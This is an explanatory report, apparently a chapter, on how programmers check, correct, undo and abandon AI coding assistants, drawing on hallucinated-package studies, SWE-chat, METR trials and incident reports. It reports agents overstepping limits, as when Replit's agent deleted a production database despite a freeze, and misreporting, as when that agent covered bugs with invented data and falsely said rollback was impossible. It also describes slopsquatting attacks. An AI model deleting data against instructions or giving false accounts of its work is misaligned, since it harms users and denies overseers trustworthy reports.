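*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent package names. In April 2026, five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 199,840 answers to programming questions. In November, Churilov looked up the package names in the live registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating every lookup at least 12 hours later. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. The share of mentions that were invented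 was lower for real Stack Overflow questions (2.3% and 3.1% in two sets) than for questions written by a language model (4.8% and 5.4%).

In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of package names and open-source models 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new test, invented 4.8%, about the same as the commercial models. Smaller open models may still do worse.

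Asking a second model is a weak way to check that a package exists, because both models may invent the same name. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up about 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same tutorials and posts, which refer to packages by informal names.

A registry is a better check, but the result needs interpreting:

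| Registry result | Possible explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No such package | The assistant invented the name | The library's own documentation, if the library exists |
| No such package | The name is right in the code but wrong for installing | The installation instructions |
| Package found | It is the one the programmer needs | Its documentation and a link from the official project |
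| Package found | It has a similar name but does something else | Its description and code |
| Package found | An attacker published it under a name that models invent | Its publisher, history and security records |

The second row exists because some packages have two names. Programmers install opencv-python, for example, but write "import cv2" in their code. Churilov earlier counted such names as inventions. Those earlier results also relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked some newer packages and so made them look imaginary; a reference has to be current as well as independent. Correcting these and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

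The last row describes an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. An attacker asks a model many questions, collects the package names it invents and publishes malicious packages under them. Running the code, the most common check, misses this attack, and trying to install a package is not a safe way to find out whether it exists. The installation fails and reveals the mistake if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has, it succeeds and malicious code can run on the programmer's computer.

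Such registrations seem to be rare. Of the 2,282 names that the models had invented, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect people. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

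These figures leave out packages that exist but are wrong for the job, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if nobody had registered it when the model produced it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a broader definition and tested small models that run on a programmer's own computer. Half of the names it classed as invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages occupying the name or as lookalikes of real ones, so checking only whether a package exists would miss them.

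### When the assistant does the searching

Many assistants can now search the web or read documentation before they answer. This should help most when the model's knowledge is out of date, for example when a library has renamed an option since the model was trained. Churilov tested models without this ability and acknowledges that looking up package names could eliminate invented packages.

*Names Can Hurt* describes an automatic lookup that checked the package names in each answer, first for whether they existed and then for signs that an existing package was suspect. If it found a problem, the model tried again or another model took over. Of 300 prompts, 76% ended in working code with no invented names. Some of the prompts were written to provoke invented names, so the share should be higher in ordinary use.

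However, an automatic lookup that treats every registered name as safe will approve a malicious package as soon as an attacker uploads it to the registry. Churilov's results show that this occasionally happens.

General web searches are harder to automate reliably because the assistant chooses what to look for. Suppose it is checking the function that splits a bill, and searches for how to divide whole numbers in Python. It will find that the double slash works as documented, and may report that the function is correct. The source is accurate, but the assistant wrongly assumed that the problem was division and didn't check whether the shares add up to the total.

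The assistant also chooses which pages to use and how to summarise them. A link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim beside it, or to a page written for an older version of the software. The assistant's summary is not independent evidence, although the page itself may be, so the programmer has to open the page and compare it with the requirement. If the assistant may have misunderstood the problem, a separate search in the programmer's own words is a better check.

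In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 93% of those who answered a question about sources said it was at least somewhat important that AI answers cite them. The company's summary of the survey, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports that 16% visit Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than in 2025. This doesn't show that most citations go unread, because developers may be checking sources on other sites.

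### Documentation and colleagues alongside AI

AI has not replaced the older sources. In the 2026 survey, 83% of respondents said they search online for answers and 70% said they ask an AI. In February 2026, Stack Overflow had also surveyed almost 900 of its users about learning, in research designed with OpenAI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 1% learn with AI alone, while 58% use both AI and technical documentation. Experienced developers were about as likely to start with documentation (30%) as with AI (29%). Early-career developers more often started with AI.

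Stack Overflow interprets this overlap as developers checking what AI tells them. The survey answers don't show this, because someone who uses both may read the documentation for one topic and ask an AI about another. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that developers still need human-written answers, and people who answer its surveys are probably more attached to such sources than other programmers are.

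Colleagues remain important for questions about a particular project. When developers were asked in the 2026 survey where they look for specific answers, 72% chose the people they work with, ahead of the code (63%) and documentation (60%). But the scientists whom O'Brien and colleagues studied rarely mentioned asking a colleague to check AI-generated code. These results are compatible because a developer may rely on colleagues in general without consulting one about a particular piece of code, and scientists often program alone.

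Developers may ask another person for help when they distrust an AI's answer. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the 2025 edition asked developers why they would still ask somebody for help in a future where AI could do most coding tasks. The most common reason, chosen by 75%, was "When I don't trust AI's answers". These responses describe what developers expect to do, and asking for help out of distrust helps only with errors they already suspect.

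In *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025), members of a developer panel reported spending less time communicating with others, partly because AI can explain code and find out who wrote it. The paper also suggests that people might use the time saved on simple questions to discuss harder ones. One adviser to the study preferred assistants that put people in touch with whoever wrote a relevant document to ones that just summarise it.

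Asking other people would be useful when the missing information isn't written down anywhere. For example, the company's accountants may always charge the extra cent to the person who made the booking, and the programmer can learn that only by asking them.

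## Editing, undoing and taking over the work

A programmer can recover from an assistant's mistake even if the assistant can't identify the mistake. For example, once the accountants have said which party pays the extra cent, adding that rule to the function may take the programmer less time than explaining it to the assistant. The programmer can also stop the assistant, discard its code or return the project to an earlier state.

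### Five ways to step in

| Action | What the programmer does | When it is cheaper than explaining the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting | Stops an agent while it is still working | The agent has plainly started on the wrong job |
| Editing | Keeps the answer and changes part of it | The repair is shorter than a description of it |
| Discarding | Deletes the new code or never uses it | Nothing in the answer is worth keeping |
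| Reverting | Returns files to a saved earlier state | The agent changed many files, and the last good state is recent |
| Finishing by hand | Writes the rest of the code | The programmer knows how, and explanations keep failing |

Programmers often need more than one of these methods. Interrupting an agent doesn't undo its changes, so if it has already changed six files, the programmer still has to revert or repair them. Reverting removes good changes along with bad ones, so if five of the six files are right, editing the sixth is probably better.

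*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* provides the clearest evidence that effort drives the choice to take over. Among breakdowns whose outcome was visible in the conversation, developers reported taking over in 5.52% overall, but in 13.33% when the agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing which changes to remove. Takeovers were also more common in code editors (7.31%) than on the command line (3.02%), perhaps because a programmer in an editor already has the code open.

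### How often programmers stop or correct an agent

SWE-chat has the most detailed data on these actions in real projects. Its September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one session. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool, so its developers strongly influence the results.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users in Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, together about half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. These rates stayed fairly stable between January and September 2026.

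Users have little time to interrupt most turns. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% ended within a minute and a half. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was finishing a plan before starting to code, although this step made up only 0.1% of all actions. Stopping at this point is easy because there is no new code to undo. Claude Code also asks for approval here, so some of these interruptions may be users declining a plan.

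Users also interrupt the agent when it has obviously misunderstood them. One user asked for a change to a README, the text file that introduces a project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and resent the request word for word.

Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections and reports of failure as pushback. The 45.7% pushback rate isn't the share of the agent's answers that were wrong, partly because corrections include changes of mind, such as deciding to skip the tests after all. A small language model classified the messages, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human experts 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. The researchers also instructed it to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases if a message contained words like "wrong" or "I said".

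The rate is about nine times that found by Tang and colleagues, who reported five breakdowns per 100 command-line messages. Part of the difference is that they counted each breakdown once, even if the developer spent several messages on it. Neither figure measures how often the assistants made errors.

### What happened to the code that agents wrote

Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agents' code programmers kept by reconstructing each file's history. They started with the version before the agent edited it and replayed the agent's recorded edits in order. After each edit, they labelled every line as already present or written by the agent. Then they compared the result with the committed version.

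Suppose an agent writes three lines of the bill function and then replaces one of them. It has produced four lines, and three remain when it finishes. The programmer deletes one and commits the other two. Half of the lines the agent produced have survived, or two thirds of those that remained when it finished. Baumann and colleagues report both measures:

coding efficiency = surviving lines ÷ all lines the agent produced

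code survival rate = surviving lines ÷ lines remaining when the agent finished

Across SWE-chat, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the code survival rate was 65.4%. The table uses coding efficiency. Its third row is 100% minus the sum of the other three.

| What happened to the agent's lines | All | Collaborative sessions | Vibe coding sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| They survived into a commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
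| The agent rewrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| The programmer changed them | about 2.7% | about 3.1% | about 2.1% |
| The programmer deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Programmers deleted about ten times as many of the agent's lines as they changed. Code that was deleted and rewritten in another file would also count as deleted, but this seems to be rare. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted pieces didn't reappear in the commit in any form, four reappeared with few changes, and four resembled something in the commit.

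The figures cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits. The breakdown also excludes sessions in which the programmer wrote all the committed code, although the agent may have written code in those sessions that the programmer threw away. The April release had a different sample, so its figures should not be combined with these.

Programmers may discard code for reasons other than errors. They might delete an agent's short debugging script once they have found where a calculation loses a cent, ask for two designs and keep one, or drop a feature that works. They may also commit code with errors they haven't noticed.

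This makes the higher survival in vibe coding hard to interpret. Baumann and colleagues use the term for sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which make up 41.1% of the total. They suggest that the agent's output may have suited the task better or that users may have examined it less.

The definition of vibe coding probably also contributes. If a programmer deletes ten faulty lines from a 100-line commit and writes ten replacements, the session counts as collaborative. The vibe coding group therefore contains hardly any sessions in which the programmer replaced much of the agent's code by hand. But agents also rewrote less of their own code in vibe coding sessions, which the definition doesn't explain.

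Users pushed back about as often in vibe coding sessions as in others, so they weren't accepting everything. However, a programmer can complain that a button is in the wrong place without reading any code. Commits from these sessions also introduced more security weaknesses per line, which rarely show when someone tries out a program. Reading less of the code therefore probably explains part of the difference, though nobody has measured how much.

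Vibe coding cost more despite its higher survival, with a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines compared with $0.92 in collaborative sessions. The comparison favours collaborative work because its committed lines include those the programmer typed, which incurred no model fees.

### Returning files to an earlier state

Version control is the oldest way to undo an agent's work. A programmer who commits the project before giving an agent a task can later return a single file or the whole project to that commit. If the agent's changes are already in a commit, Git can add a commit that reverses them and leaves the history intact.

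Git can reliably restore only what somebody has committed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 failures by the agents that maintain his personal notes and scripts. In one, an agent ran "git reset --hard", a command that returns files to the last commit, and wiped notes he hadn't committed. He then added a check that blocks destructive commands before they run. Only six of the 118 failures involved destructive or risky actions, but this is one person's record of one repository.

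Many coding tools also save checkpoints, which are automatic snapshots of the project, so that programmers don't have to remember to commit. Claude Code's version works as follows, according to Anthropic's documentation:

1. Claude Code saves the state of the files it edits before each new prompt.
2. If something goes wrong, the programmer types "/rewind" and gets a list of the session's prompts.
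3. The programmer selects the prompt to return to.
4. The programmer chooses to restore the code, the conversation or both.
5. If the programmer restores the conversation, the selected prompt reappears in the input box, ready for editing.

Restoring only the code leaves the failed attempt in the agent's context, which is useful if the agent should avoid the same approach. Restoring both the code and the conversation removes the failed attempt but keeps the earlier instructions, which a fresh session would lose.

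A rewind can leave some of the agent's changes in place. Claude Code tracks changes made with its file-editing tools but not those made by shell commands, such as a command that replaces a word in every file. A rewind usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. It also skips files that are links to other files and normally misses changes the programmer makes outside Claude Code.

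These gaps could affect many sessions. In SWE-chat, more than 45% of agents' actions were shell commands, and Claude Code used at least one subagent in 48% of its sessions. Many of those commands only read files or ran tests, so a rewind probably misses a much smaller share of changes. But a programmer who doesn't compare the restored files with the last commit may end up with a mix of old and new code.

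Other tools have similar features and gaps. GitHub (2025) added checkpoints to Copilot in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, that restore both the files and the chat history. Programmers can also keep or undo individual edits there, but the list of edits leaves out changes made through terminal commands and scripts, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. Cursor, another code editor, stores its checkpoints on the programmer's computer and deletes old ones automatically. The checkpoints cover only the agent's changes. Cursor's cloud agents have no restore button, according to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*.

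Docker's *Snapshots* explains that Docker's agent keeps its snapshots in a second, hidden Git repository, so undoing a turn never alters the project's own commits. Anthropic and Cursor both tell users to keep using Git for permanent history. Claude Code's file snapshots cover only the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and normally disappear about 30 days after the session last saved one.

### Damage outside the project's files

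Restoring files doesn't reverse what the code has already done. If the faulty bill function has gone live and customers have paid 999 cents for a 1,000-cent meal, reverting the code won't collect the missing cents. The live service will keep running the faulty version until somebody deploys the restored one. A file checkpoint also can't unsend emails, reverse payments or restore deleted customer records.

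Damage of this kind seems to be rare. Tang and colleagues judged that 90.50% of the 16,118 breakdowns they studied led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In nearly all the rest, the conversation didn't show whether there was any damage.

| What the agent damaged | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
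|---|---|---|
| Code or the current task | 1,039 | 1 |
| The wider project, such as its Git history | 250 | 4 |
| The programmer's environment or settings | 28 | 1 |
| Outside systems | 44 | 5 |
| Total | 1,361 | 11 |

Only one of 1,040 cases of damage to code was hard to reverse, compared with five of 49 cases involving outside systems. Outside systems made up a larger share of the damage in command-line sessions (7.82%) than in editor sessions (1.60%), probably because command-line agents do more deployment work and call more external services.

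In one of the 11 cases, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent repeatedly changed the settings of the service that stored the user accounts, which made the service delete the existing accounts and start again. The developer reverted the code, but that didn't restore the lost data, which had to be recovered by hand. When a later change would have deleted the accounts again, the developer told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a safe recovery.

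The count of 11 is uncertain. Two human experts agreed on the severity of the damage in only 71% of a sample of cases, and the model that labelled the full set matched their final labels in 64%. When the researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with another model, hard-to-reverse damage made up less than 2% of breakdowns. This supports the conclusion that such damage is rare, but its true share could still be many times higher than 0.07%.

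Developers noticed and objected to every one of these breakdowns, sometimes before the agent could do anything worse, so the low figure also doesn't show that agents are safe without supervision.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was posting about an app he was building on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software for people who may not know how to code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he was enthusiastic for the first week, then complained on 18 July that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. Soon afterwards he found that it had deleted his production database, the one behind the live app.

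The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was not to change anything. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent ran "npm run db:push", a command that normally applies a new structure to a database. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run the command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so the reply is poor evidence of the cause.

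The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data, that there were no automatic backups and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all. News reports agree that he got the data back but differ on how. Fortune wrote that he recovered it manually, while heise online wrote that he could import a backup.

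Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim against the documentation. The Stack quoted a passage from Replit's help pages stating that a rollback also reversed database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent and discovered that it was wrong.

According to heise online, Lemkin described the project as a demonstration app, but the deleted data was real and he lost about 100 hours of work. Most of the story is based on his posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. In a post quoted by NDTV, Masad promised a refund and an investigation, and announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases, which programmers use for testing, from production ones. The company was also working on a mode that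 would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

Telling an agent to stop is weaker protection than making the action impossible. Lemkin, who had gone back to using Replit, tried to impose another freeze on 20 July and reported that the agent broke it within seconds. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, even if it ignores its instructions.

The separation also changed recovery. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the project's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database. An agent that told a user a checkpoint rollback couldn't restore production data would now be right. The data might still be recoverable, because Replit keeps a separate history of the production database, for seven days by default. The owner can inspect the database as it was at an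 earlier time without changing anything, then restore it to that point.

That restore replaces the live data. If the agent deletes some records at noon and customers place orders until one o'clock, going back to 11:59 removes those orders too. The owner can afterwards choose an even earlier moment but not a later one, so anyone who needs the orders has to copy them before the restore. Restoring the database doesn't change the code, so to bring both back to the same moment, the owner also has to roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

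## Giving up on the assistant

After undoing an assistant's work, a programmer still has to decide who should do the original task. Lemkin went back to Replit's agent within days of losing his database. Other programmers give up on the assistant, which can mean several things.

Suppose the assistant has failed twice to repair the bill function. One programmer drops the request and asks for help with the layout of the receipt instead, so the function keeps losing a cent. Another writes the missing lines alone, which is called abandonment. That programmer stops using the assistant for the task but may return to the same chat tomorrow. A third accepts the faulty function because the restaurant can afford to lose a cent. This isn't over-reliance, because the programmer knows the answer is wrong. Others cancel the subscription and stop using the tool altogether.

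A dropped request appears in a chat log as a change of subject. The other choices look alike there, so researchers have to watch programmers or ask them what they did.

### How many participants gave up on ChatGPT

Tie and colleagues set no time limit on their web page task because they wanted to see when people would give up on ChatGPT. In one passage, they report that 17 of the 26 participants in the original group (65%) abandoned it, while seven carried on and accepted results that didn't satisfy them. In another, they describe the 17 as participants who reported moments when they wanted to stop, but someone can want to stop and still send another prompt.

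The number comes from an interview question about when participants wanted to give up. The researchers recorded a yes if a participant had considered it, then checked the answer against the session recording, looking for long pauses, spoken remarks and signs that the participant had stopped prompting, so the 17 probably include few cases of passing irritation. Still, it is safer to read the figure as the share who seriously considered stopping than as the share who finished without ChatGPT.

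One professional stopped using ChatGPT in the second exchange, after its answers had been incomplete and had ignored details of the request. At 25 minutes and 42 seconds, the participant said, "This is not a good fix," and sent no more prompts. After a pause of more than two minutes, they switched to editing the page by hand.

One student stopped for a different reason, which was difficulty describing the task. About 23 minutes in, during the fifth exchange, the student was struggling to put one part of the page into words and said, "I can't really describe it to ChatGPT." Seven seconds later the student started building that part by hand, and worked on it for about 19 minutes. Tie and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT might have managed the job with a better description. The student had rated their own web skills at the top of the scale, so working by hand was a realistic alternative.

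Others settled for the result they had. One accepted a result that differed from what they had expected as "good enough", and two more said that further prompting had become repetitive and wasn't worth the effort. Most participants still rated ChatGPT as helpful overall, typically four out of five. These ratings are compatible with giving up, because an assistant can be useful for most of a page and still fail at one part of it.

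### What "11 times the odds" means

Using logistic regression, Tie and colleagues found that the odds of giving up were about 11 times as high with unhelpful answers as with helpful ones, and about three times as high with partially helpful answers.

Odds are not the same as probability. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

If 17 of 26 people give up, the probability is 65%, but the odds are 17 to 9, or about 1.9. Multiplying the odds by 11 raises the probability by an amount that depends on the starting probability, not by a factor of 11. The starting probabilities in this table are invented.

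| Chance of giving up with helpful answers | Odds | Odds × 11 | Chance with unhelpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.75 | 73% |
| 50% | 1 | 11 | 92% |

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4 to 32 times the odds.

### Twenty-six answers in 302 rows

The regression uses 302 rows, one for each part of the page that a participant worked on. But each participant answered the question about giving up only once, so all of that participant's rows have the same outcome.

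One professional, for example, got partially helpful answers to two prompts about the first three parts of the page, unhelpful answers to two prompts about the next two parts, and helpful answers to four prompts about the following two. This person said they hadn't wanted to give up, so all of these rows count as "did not give up", including the unhelpful ones. If someone wanted to stop because of the form at the end, the row for their profile picture also counts as "gave up", even if ChatGPT had handled the picture perfectly. The regression therefore can't show that a bad answer came before the wish to stop. At most, it shows that people who wanted to stop had received more unhelpful answers.

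The number of rows also overstates the amount of evidence, because the researchers counted a question that covered three parts of the page as three rows. They adjusted the margins of error for rows from the same person, which helps, but there are still only 26 outcomes.

The paper also describes the regression as having a separate baseline for each participant, a common way to remove differences between people. If each person has only one outcome, that baseline accounts for it completely, leaving nothing for helpfulness to explain. Either the outcome or the regression must differ from the description. The interviews support the general finding, because participants described giving up after repeated failures, but the figure of 11 deserves little weight.

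In the regression, each additional prompt was also associated with about 16% lower odds of abandonment, and Tie and colleagues interpret a high number of prompts as a sign of persistence. But people who stay longer send more prompts because they stay. If two programmers get equally poor answers and one leaves after two prompts while the other stays for ten, the data will link more prompts to staying even if the number of prompts affected neither decision. A fairer test would take everyone who had sent, say, three prompts and compare those who stopped there with those who sent a fourth.

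The coefficient for coding experience is −0.730, so more experience goes with lower odds of giving up, which agrees with the text of the paper. Taken literally, each additional year roughly halves the odds. But experience also differs between people and not between rows, so this estimate has the same weaknesses. The data on experience aren't entirely consistent either. The professional in the example above has 11 years of experience in one passage and three to five in a table. According to the paper's discussion, professionals also gave up sooner than students as the number of prompts grew, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that experience makes people persist.

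### When another attempt is worth making

One professional programmer stopped prompting the assistant because continuing would be "wasting time on something that doesn't work". Tie and colleagues describe this kind of decision as a trade-off between effort and benefit.

Suppose one more attempt costs *c* minutes and has a chance *p* of success, and doing the job by hand takes *M* minutes. Starting by hand now costs M. Trying the assistant once more costs c for certain, plus M if the attempt fails:

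expected time = c + (1 − p) × M

This is less than M if c is less than p × M.

Suppose an attempt with the assistant takes four minutes and the job takes 20 by hand. If the attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, the expected time is 4 + 0.7 × 20 = 18 minutes, so another attempt is worth making. If the chance is 0.15, the expected time is 4 + 0.85 × 20 = 21 minutes, so it is faster to stop and do the job by hand. The break-even chance is the time for an attempt divided by the time by hand, which here is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2.

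The rule doesn't include time already spent, and earlier failures matter only as evidence about p. Suppose the assistant can fix half of all problems like this one, with a 60% chance on each attempt, and can never fix the other half. Before the first attempt, p is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If that attempt fails, the chance that the assistant can fix the problem falls from 50% to 29%, and p falls to about 0.17. The first attempt was worth making, but a second isn't unless the programmer has something new to tell the assistant.

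The programmer's time per attempt, c, has to include checking the answer. If writing a prompt takes 30 seconds and testing the result takes another ten minutes, c is ten and a half minutes. With a coding agent, c can be shorter than the wait because the programmer can do something else in the meantime.

Under this rule, whether to try again depends on how long the person would take to do the work without the assistant. An expert who could repair the bill function in five minutes shouldn't spend four minutes on another attempt unless p is above 0.8. A beginner who would need 200 minutes to learn how to do it can reasonably try again at p = 0.03. So a student who keeps prompting long after a professional would have stopped isn't necessarily making a mistake.

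The rule assumes an answer is correct once the programmer has checked it, although wrong code can pass a check. It also leaves out what people learn by doing the work themselves. Because it considers only the next attempt, it omits any benefit from a failed attempt that rules out a possible cause.

### Why people misjudge the chance of success

Programmers have to guess how likely another attempt is to succeed, and the assistant's answers provide little help, because the fifth can be worded as confidently as the first. Some people also misjudge why the attempts failed. The student who blamed themselves for ten failed attempts had reason to think that better wording would work. The professional who stopped after four had apparently concluded that it wouldn't.

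The programmer and the assistant may also work from the same mistaken idea of the problem. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of developers who had to understand and change unfamiliar code, describes one participant who got stuck after following an incorrect plan from ChatGPT. The participant knew that the program needed debugging but not how to debug it, and asked ChatGPT how to run it in debug mode. The instructions led to further problems with the participant's set-up. The participant kept asking about the latest obstacle, although the original plan was wrong. ChatGPT easily helped another participant with debugging, so past success with a similar question can be a poor guide.

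A third participant in that study avoided a similar problem. ChatGPT wrongly suggested changing an existing interface, a piece of code that defines how other parts of the program fit together, because the participant hadn't supplied all the interfaces. Instead of making the change immediately, the participant read more of the code and then gave ChatGPT the full set. An attempt may have almost no chance of success when information is missing, but trying again may be well worth it once that information is added.

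People can underestimate p too, as the student who couldn't describe part of the web page may have done.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

People also misjudge how much time an assistant saves. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers, run between February and June 2025. The tools tested are now several generations old, so the trial does not measure the effect of current assistants.

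The developers worked on well-established open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't allowed, they could still use search engines.

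The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. Developers recorded how long they spent on each one, and many also recorded their screens. The researchers used the predictions to adjust for how difficult the tasks were, then compared the times:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without it) − 1

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and at the end of the study they still believed that it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts also expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

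The measured time included checking the code. Developers worked on each task until they were satisfied, another developer usually reviewed the result, and time spent on corrections after the review also counted. An assistant that produced code quickly but left a lot to read, test and correct could therefore slow a developer down. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to find out how developers spent their time. They considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed, unclear or missing.

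Developers in the trial were free to stop using AI at any time. If they had always dropped it when working by hand was quicker, permission to use it shouldn't have slowed them down. They probably started or continued using AI on tasks where it slowed them down, and didn't notice. Some may have known it was slower and used it anyway, because prompting can be less tiring than typing, but that doesn't explain why they believed they had been faster.

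The stopping rule is also strictest for these developers. They knew their projects extremely well, so M was small and an attempt needed a high chance of success. Programmers on unfamiliar projects may have gained time with the same tools. Becker and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which developers did set exercises 21% and 56% faster with AI. The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

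### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
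| 47 new developers, second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean developers were faster with AI. Both newer intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time.

The experiment's main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They had to do about half of their tasks without it, and a growing number refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

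These choices probably make AI look less useful than it was, because the experiment lost the people and tasks AI was likely to help most. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound and believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. Pay also fell from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off developers who would have agreed to work without AI at the higher rate. Time had become harder to measure too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

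Developers' refusal to give up AI doesn't show that they were right about the time it saved. Developers in the first trial also believed that AI made them faster, but the measured results didn't support that belief. The measured results now point in the same direction as developers' beliefs, though much less strongly.

METR has since tried cheaper methods. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and these estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound and assumes that the real productivity gain is substantially lower. This is plausible, partly because the sessions include only work that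 staff chose to give to Claude Code, some of which they might never have done by hand.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The difference may arise because people use AI for quick extras, such as a polished dashboard, that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth making. When asked about March 2025, the median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although the trial in which developers became slower was under way at that time. The survey covered different people and asked about value, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the self-reports.

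METR is also cautious about reported gains. Its staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Researchers also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. They could see public work from two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI tools for a month. This figure is uncertain because METR used a language model to estimate salaries, and some respondents offered more than their estimated salary. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Even so, few of these respondents seem close to giving up AI tools.

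### Reasons for giving up on code or on the tool

Surveys offer better evidence on why programmers reject a piece of generated code than on why they stop using an assistant. *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023), with 410 respondents, found that programmers most often gave up on generated code because it didn't do what they intended or didn't meet certain requirements. Only 12% regularly gave up because they didn't understand the code, 10% because it was too complicated and 10% because it used unfamiliar library functions.

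In the web page study, by contrast, long or needlessly complicated answers were common failures, probably because most participants were students with little web experience. The survey also covered what people did with individual pieces of code. Someone who rejects several suggestions may still keep using the tool, and 63% of the respondents said they regularly succeeded in modifying the code they received.

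More recent surveys measure use and dissatisfaction but don't connect them. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), based on a survey of more than 49,000 developers, reports that use rose in 2025 while trust fell. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that about 46% of respondents didn't trust the accuracy of AI tools and 66% were frustrated by answers that were "almost right, but not quite", though 47.1% used AI every day.

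Another 16.2% said they didn't use AI, which includes both people who had tried an assistant and stopped and people who had never started. The survey didn't separate the two groups, since respondents could say only that they used AI daily, weekly or monthly, planned to use it soon, or didn't use it. The frustration with almost-right answers doesn't explain why anyone stopped either, because daily users could report it too.

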